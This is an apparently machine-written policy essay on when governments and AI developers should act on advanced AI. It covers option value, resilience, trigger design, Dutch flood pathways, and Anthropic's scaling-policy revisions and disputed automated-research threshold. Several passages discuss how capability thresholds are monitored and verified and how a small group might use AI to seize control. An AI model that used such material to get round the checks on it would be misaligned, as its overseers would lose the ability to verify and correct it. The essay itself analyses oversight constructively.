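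They give two main reasons why the answer fails elsewhere. One is that some problems arise before trustworthy superintelligence exists. Their best example is a small group using moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence could not be relied on to undo this later, because the group would control it.

The reason is weaker for cyberattacks and disinformation. The AI that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can also help to repair it, so defenders may only need tools as good as the attackers', not superintelligence. But they often lack permission to use such tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts cannot easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement rules and training staff would fix part of this, and both cost little but have long lead times. Early work may not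 solve a problem just because the problem arrives early, so planners still have to ask what the work would achieve.

The other reason is that some opportunities close before superintelligence arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives chosen now may still be in charge when it does. Precedents also last a long time. The most recent significant agreement on outer space has stood for almost 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new ones by around 2027.

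Their most original example is an agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence, which is possible only while nobody knows who will gain them. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the benefits to a 20 per cent chance of having them all, but once one country has secured them, it has no reason to share.

The two countries can reach a deal even if they have some idea of who will win, but not if both are overconfident. Suppose that the winner would take everything and that each country values a share *s* of the benefits at √*s*, so that the first part of the prize matters most. A country that puts its own chance of winning at *p* will accept any share of at least *p*². If both think they have an even chance, each would settle for a quarter, which leaves half the prize to bargain over. If Washington is 90 per cent sure of winning and Beijing thinks its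 chance is 50 per cent, their demands of 81 and 25 per cent add up to more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible even though either could still win.

The harder problem is making the winner keep a promise to share. If a country has no reason to share after winning, it has no reason to honour that promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very challenging. The argument therefore supports arrangements that are hard to undo, such as spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, more than it supports a treaty alone. These arrangements take longer to build, which is a reason to start on them early.

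Countries can also agree to rules that take effect only if circumstances change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would apply once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy. Countries would give up almost nothing if that never happened, and governments might accept the limits because the prospect seems remote. But politicians rarely spend years negotiating over remote prospects, so the best time to negotiate may be a short period when they take the stakes seriously but still can't tell who will win.

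### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and more information is coming. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

In an invented example, a water company can let AI run its pumps now or in two years. Adopting now gains it 20 over the two years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has a serious flaw, which experience elsewhere will reveal by the end. If the company has dismissed its operators and can't go back, the flaw costs it 300. Adopting now is then worth 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −10, so the company should wait. But if it spends 5 on keeping manual controls and trained staff, and this cuts the cost of the flaw to 30, adopting now is worth 20 − 5 − 3 = 12, so the company should adopt now and keep the ability to go back.

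Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might find it impossible to remove language models even after learning that they harm pupils. In the simplest case, a sector should switch when

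Q_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. The current probability that the technology is disastrous is μ, the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is disastrous is λ, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η. The harm is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the corresponding growth rates. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch.

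In the worked example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half the adopting sectors could not switch back. The harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. By the same formula, about 29 per cent of sectors should be using the new technology after 30 years at the slower growth rate, and only 14 per cent at the faster rate.

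A better technology should spread more slowly because the harm it can do grows with its power, which makes being stuck with it worse. Most of the benefits of rapid growth also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses few of them.

The 60 years should not be taken literally. The discount rate is 4 per cent, so each unit of yearly harm counts as 500 units (1/0.002) at 3.8 per cent growth, compared with about 71 at 2.6 per cent. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so switching brings no gain at first. If it were twice as productive from the start and grew by 2.6 per cent, about a quarter of sectors should adopt it immediately and the rest within 23 years.

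Two other assumptions matter more for AI. The first is that people learn about the danger by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly from use, a general delay teaches them little, and a few closely watched trials would be better. The second is that the harm exceeds the benefits. Where it is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model is also about spreading a technology through the economy, and slowing that spread would not protect against a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory that built it. A planner would need something like the pause Bostrom describes to address that danger.

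Companies bear only part of the harm they cause, so they adopt new technology too quickly, and the sectors that adopt first may be the most dangerous ones. Taxing every sector at the same rate slows adoption but cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt. A government can correct it by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait until the technology has a track record, a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks, which suggests that the order is already wrong.

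### The asymmetry of costs

Many advocates of early action argue that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues call this the "asymmetry of costs" and present the strongest argument for each side.

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators may improvise badly, and countries with a clearer strategy may pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for skilled staff, laboratories that can test AI, and a way of tracking progress, but the money won't be wasted because it will still have them.

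The case against precaution is that it can itself do harm. Rules written too soon may impose costs that large companies can absorb but start-ups cannot. For example, an invented compliance cost of $2 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a firm with $1 billion in sales and 40 per cent at a firm with $5 million. Restrictions on open models can leave a few laboratories with more power, and badly drafted security rules can stop defenders from using the AI tools they need. The asymmetry argument also sets no limit on how much precaution to take, as the earlier example with three plans showed.

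Both sides are right about different measures. The asymmetry is convincing for capacity, such as a testing team, because it stays useful and a government can shrink it if progress is slow. It is much less convincing for binding rules, because acting early can also cause irreversible harm. For example, a start-up that closed because of a premature law does not reopen when Parliament repeals it.

Winter and Bullock take a similar position in *Radical Optionality*. A government can act too early or too late, so they want it to build the capacity to act and keep as many choices open as possible. They call the case for this "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. That goes a little too far, because options cost money and can be dangerous. An emergency power to take over data centres would help a responsible government in a crisis, but also a leader who wanted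 to seize control. The law creating such a power should specify who can end it and when.

Another way to avoid premature rules is to let companies proceed and make them pay for any harm. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios this works better than restricting companies beforehand, because courts can use information that nobody had at the start. Liability suits harms that are limited and reversible. But a company worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 1 per cent of it, so it has too little reason to be careful. For harms on that scale, a government needs some safeguards beforehand.

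### Resilience and slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues would spend much more on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risk. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is resilient to a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

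Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change, and with the desire to protect existing institutions from change altogether. In medicine, for example, enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slow trials are an obstacle, but they look for ways to reduce it, for instance by asking whether simulation could replace part of the testing.

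Resilience measures are useful even if AI progress is slow, because backup power, spare hospital capacity and tested recovery plans also help against storms, ordinary criminals and natural pandemics. They take a long time to put in place, so they are among the measures to start now. They help least against disasters that leave nobody able to recover, or that leave the wrong people in charge.

Resilience may not be neglected for much longer. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year. But the committed money may not have been spent yet, and such a fashionable term can cover almost anything. Before assuming that hospitals, grids and laboratories no longer need help, a funder should find out which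 ones the money will reach.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse less than it first appears. Both treat alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only part of the answer, and both start from the fact that institutions change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues infer that AI's effects will arrive at the pace of institutions, while MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that institutions will fail to keep up with them. Each side is probably right about some effects. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals before it helps patients, but a cyberattack can do damage without anyone's approval. AI's benefits may therefore come more slowly than its harms, which strengthens the case for resilience even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the speed of research.

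Several projects would appeal to supporters of both views. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want an agreed point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Identifying that point would require good measurements. Both groups also want to reform public institutions, and better use of AI inside government would serve either programme. A funder who can't decide between the two views should start with this shared work.

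Beyond that, MacAskill and Moorhouse would probably fund different work from Kapoor and colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse would fund work on space law, on the rights that conscious AI systems might deserve, and on ways of sharing power after superintelligence. Most of that can wait if institutions limit how fast AI changes society. Kapoor and colleagues would fund faster drug testing and studies of how AI affects jobs, which matter less if superintelligence is about to transform both. They also disagree about slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can buy valuable time, but object to making it the main defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to slow the fastest period of change, and even suggest starting it earlier so that it is spread over more years. Starting earlier is risky because it takes away years that people would otherwise have had to prepare.

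### Matching policies to evidence

Sarma and colleagues sort government policies by the kind of evidence that should determine their timing. Ministers can use the scheme without agreeing on a date for AGI. The categories overlap, though, because one new capability can raise a security concern and change research priorities at the same time.

Security policy should follow demonstrated capability, as in the earlier biosecurity agency case. A government should also ask whether the capability changes much in practice, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen may still not help someone without a laboratory. But by the time a test reveals a dangerous capability, there may be no time left to prepare. The government therefore needs skilled testers and access to new models before their release. Sarma and colleagues also advise it to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

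Governments should support research continuously. Research programmes, specialist training and computing centres all take years to produce results, so a government that starts and stops funding with every new forecast will pay to start many projects and get little from them. It can still change what it funds while keeping the budget steady. If AI may soon do much of the routine analysis, money spent on people, equipment and good data will probably stay useful for longer than money spent on work that AI could quickly repeat. Under the shortest timelines, even this spending may not produce results soon enough, and Sarma and colleagues would then put the quickest measures first.

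Ministers can base labour policy on observed job losses, wages and productivity, so they don't need to guess years ahead which occupations AI will replace. But Sarma and colleagues estimate that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs require years of legislative and administrative work, and that AI could displace large numbers of people in less time than that. A government can therefore wait to see who is losing work before it decides the size of the payments and which occupations to cover, but it has to have the law, the payment system and the reserve fund in place beforehand.

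## Setting triggers and revising the plan

A standby system helps only if somebody switches it on in time. In the earlier income-support example, ministers argued over the April figures, and the first payments did not go out until September. A trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, at which people review a plan or begin an action, so that they can have most of the argument before the crisis.

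### What a trigger has to specify

A complete trigger has six parts. For the income-support system they might be as follows, with invented figures:

- The indicator is the number of new unemployment claims by office workers.
- The level is 30 per cent above the same month of the previous year.
- The national statistics office measures it and publishes the result within three weeks.
- The labour minister decides, but payments go ahead if the minister has not decided within 14 days.
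- What follows is six months of payments to everyone who qualifies.
- The deadline for the first payments is 30 days after the decision.

If the crucial figure came out at the end of April, workers would have money by mid-June instead of September.

Many proposed triggers consist only of an indicator and a level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their long-timeline assumptions once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are sensible warning signs, but a ministry that adopted them would also have to name who judges what "substantially" means, because the ministry and a developer could disagree about the same laboratory.

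### Adaptive pathways and the Dutch floods

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) sets out the best-known method for linking triggers to a sequence of actions, which comes from Dutch water management. For each measure, planners identify its tipping point, the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough, and the other measures that could then take over. They draw the result like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where they can change to another. Because a tipping point is a condition rather than a date, planners who disagree about how fast the sea is rising can still use the same map.

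The IJsselmeer, a lake behind a dam in the north of the Netherlands, is a good example. River water drains from the lake into the sea at low tide. This works less well as the sea rises, and eventually the Dutch will have to pump more water out or let the lake rise and strengthen the dikes around it. Suppose, with invented figures, that natural drainage fails after the sea has risen 35 centimetres, and that pumps take ten years to build. Work then has to start at 31 centimetres if the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, or at 26 if it rises 9 millimetres a year. The trigger is the tipping point minus the rise expected during the lead time, so a cautious planner uses the fastest plausible rise.

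AI capabilities tend to grow by multiplication, so the planner divides instead of subtracting:

trigger level = tipping point / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose a safeguard takes two years to prepare and must be ready before AI's time horizon reaches a working year, about 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, work should start when it reaches about 186 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, work should start at about 20 hours, which public models have already passed. A planner should write down the assumed pace next to every trigger level and recalculate the level when the pace changes.

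### If-then commitments

AI developers adopted a similar idea, the if-then commitment, in 2023. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, explained it to a wider audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). These commitments are attractive because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a developer can decide who will act and how without predicting when.

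Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. These policies also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

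In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company kept its existing safeguards and turned more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

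Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The original idea assumed that tests would reveal a clear line between safe and dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

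Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They are right that an empty promise gives false reassurance. But they also accept that something was lost, since a real pause would have been a far more convincing signal of serious danger than a published report can be.

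### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's February policy kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic then revised the policy four times in under five months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new version of this threshold among the changes.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can reach the threshold in two ways. First, its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Second, Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice the pace it would otherwise have had, and twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and that the trend is likely to lead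 to further acceleration.

Doubling the pace of AI progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had seen the private version of the report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

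In the ninefold illustration, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. No available measurement could reliably distinguish the two. The range of 1.3 to 3 that Mowshowitz reports for METR's later estimate would mean a gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold.

The announcements in November were just as hard to interpret. On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that the company had already met it. Anthropic's 9 November description of its newest model said the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.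 All of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the others are about the company's direction.

Counting expected progress toward a trigger is good design, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that forecasts were among the material Anthropic would not let METR publish.

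### What a self-set trigger can do

Anthropic chose the indicator, changed the level, supplied the data and declared the result. Under the February rules, its chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say on whether its risk assessments are adequate. Williams and Freund describe this as a company grading its own homework.

They also report a worry that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. In November Anthropic did declare a threshold, before it had observed the full effect. This fits the argument that companies are more candid when candour has less serious consequences for them. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law penalises companies that mislead investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in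 the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so securities law may have contributed to the declaration as much as the safety policy did.

The consequences are the weakest part of the trigger. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. These measures are useful, but the policy sets no date for them in its list of thresholds. A complete trigger would have settled the implications of meeting the threshold beforehand, but Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". The trigger also did not require Anthropic to pause or slow down, although Amodei had publicly urged the industry to slow down in September.

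Outside review made the episode much more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic had invited METR and could redact what METR published. A better arrangement would require the developer to hand over the data, have an independent body measure progress, and leave the decision to a public authority. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues want governments to verify and enforce developers' commitments. They add that published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm that one has been crossed.

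### How many signals to wait for

Even a measurement made honestly and independently can give a false alarm. In a hypothetical example, suppose a signal fires in 90 per cent of accelerations and 20 per cent of other cases, and the planner initially puts the chance of an acceleration at 20 per cent. In 1,000 such situations, 200 would be accelerations, and the signal would fire in 180 of them. It would also fire in 160 of the other 800. After one signal, the chance of an acceleration is therefore 180/340, or about 53 per cent.

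A second, independent signal of the same quality would fire in 162 of those 180 real cases and 32 of the 160 false ones, raising the chance to about 84 per cent. If the first signal had not fired, the chance would have fallen to 3 per cent.

Independence matters because two measures that both rely on programming tests may be wrong at the same time. If, once the first signal had fired, the second fired in 95 per cent of the real cases and 60 per cent of the false ones, the chance that the case was real would rise only to 64 per cent. A planner should therefore pair signals of different kinds, such as a capability test and the share of research work that a developer hands to AI.

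Whether 53 per cent is enough depends on the action. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of a real acceleration is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + loss avoided if the acceleration is real)

| Action (invented figures) | Cost of a false alarm | Loss avoided if real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every month instead of every year | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Staff and fund a standby system | 10 | 30 | 25% |
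| Pause the largest training runs | 150 | 50 | 75% |

Monthly measurement is already worthwhile at 20 per cent, so the planner should start it without waiting for a signal. The standby system requires one signal, and the pause requires two independent ones. If a pause would avoid a loss of 850 instead of 50, it would be worthwhile above 15 per cent, and the planner should pause before any signal appears. People who argue about whether a threshold has been reached may actually disagree about the size of this loss.

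The same costs determine the level at which an indicator should fire. Suppose that, with a higher level, it would fire in only 60 per cent of real accelerations but also in only 4 per cent of other cases. The table gives the average combined cost of missed accelerations and false alarms.

| Action | Low level (90% / 20%) | High level (60% / 4%) | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby system | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6 |
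| Pause | 25 | 8.8 | 10 |

The low trigger level is better for the standby system because a false alarm does little harm. For the pause, the high level is best, and the low level is worse than never acting. One indicator can therefore have several trigger levels, with the lowest for preparations that do little harm if they prove unnecessary and the highest for restrictions that would do a lot.

### Automatic tripwires or a promise to think again

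Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure regular assessment, with explicit triggers for reconsidering the plan, rather than as tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached the ceiling of tests meant to last for years, and gained users rapidly, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

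Governments did not act when AI passed a bar exam, but they had not promised to, so their inaction does not show that a promise would have failed. It does show that an impressive result alone rarely makes a government act, which is a reason to commit in advance.

The strongest argument for binding commitments is that people find reasons to carry on when stopping is expensive. Mengesha and colleagues argue that without enforcement, commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. Commitments can also make an organisation prepare. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with weapons because the company's policy set a goal that many teams had to work together to reach.

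Karnofsky also saw commitments do harm at Anthropic. Security staff concentrated on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and may have neglected duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. The next level of security seemed impossible to reach in time without halting development, so the requirement gave them little practical direction. A rule written years ahead can commit people to the wrong safeguard, and they may then follow the rule's wording without achieving its purpose.

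Planners can make a trigger more or less binding depending on the action it sets off. Cheap and reversible steps, such as extra testing or hiring, can begin automatically. For expensive or irreversible steps, the trigger can start a review with a fixed deadline, after which the action goes ahead unless a named official publishes reasons for stopping it. Officials can then still stop the action, but not by ignoring it. If a pause only works when rivals also pause, the commitment has to cover them too, through law or an agreement between countries.

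### When the measurement fails

Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and test questions leak into training data. A saturated test cannot measure further progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, reports that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had already saturated. A planner should choose a test's replacement before models reach its ceiling, keep some questions secret, and run the old and new tests side by side for a while. If no replacement exists, it is safer to treat the capability level as reached until someone shows otherwise, as Anthropic did with its weapons safeguards in 2025.

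Staff opinion is a poor basis for a trigger. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had cited a survey of how its employees used its models, but METR considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing.

Only AI companies have the data for some of the best signals, such as how many experiments AI agents run, how often those experiments fail, and who chooses the research problems. Each company has reason to keep this data private as long as its rivals do. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies start recording it in a standard format now, so that they could share it securely with regulators later. Starting early is worthwhile because a regulator that first asks for the figures in an emergency will have no earlier ones to compare them with.

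Measurements will also be open to dispute, so a trigger needs a rule for uncertain readings. With a threshold of two and METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a trigger based on the best estimate would be right at its threshold, one based on the top of the range would already have fired, and one based on the bottom would not have fired yet. The less money and effort an action takes, the more sensible it is to use the top of the range.

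### A calendar for review

The Dutch government reviews its main flood strategies every six years, which is often enough because sea level changes slowly. If AI's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about a million-fold over the same period. Sarma and colleagues consider even annual assessments too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s.

The table gives a possible calendar for a government, with the growth in the time horizon between reviews if the recent pace continued.

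| Interval | Growth between reviews | Task |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | Read and publish the indicators |
| Three months | 1.8 times | Update the range of arrival dates and recalculate trigger levels |
| Six months | 3.2 times | Retest policies against the scenarios and replace tests near their ceiling |
| One year | 10 times | Rehearse a full response and revise budgets and laws |

Events should also prompt a review. Once a trigger is met, officials might have two weeks to hold the review or begin the action. Anthropic's February policy combines scheduled and event-based reviews, with a risk report every three to six months and an extra assessment within 30 days if the company decides a new internal model is risky enough to need one.

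Reviewing too often can take time from other work and produce more false alarms. Anthropic once required a full assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model, but lengthened the interval to six months because teams were running tests instead of improving them. If an indicator gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of months, independently each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 per cent. Requiring two alarms in a row before acting lowers the chance of a false trigger to about 32 per cent but delays the response by a month. Monthly checks should therefore be short and mostly automatic, and should trigger only actions that take little time or money.

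Planners will have to revise the triggers as they learn more. Whoever changes a trigger should publish the old and new versions, the reasons for the change, and the latest measurements under both. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether planners changed a trigger because the science improved or because the old version was about to become inconvenient.

A plan also needs a rule for ending its measures. The income-support scheme could open when claims are 30 per cent above the previous year and stop taking new applicants only after claims have stayed less than 15 per cent above normal for three months. If the same threshold were used for both, the scheme would open and close every few weeks when the increase hovered around 30 per cent.
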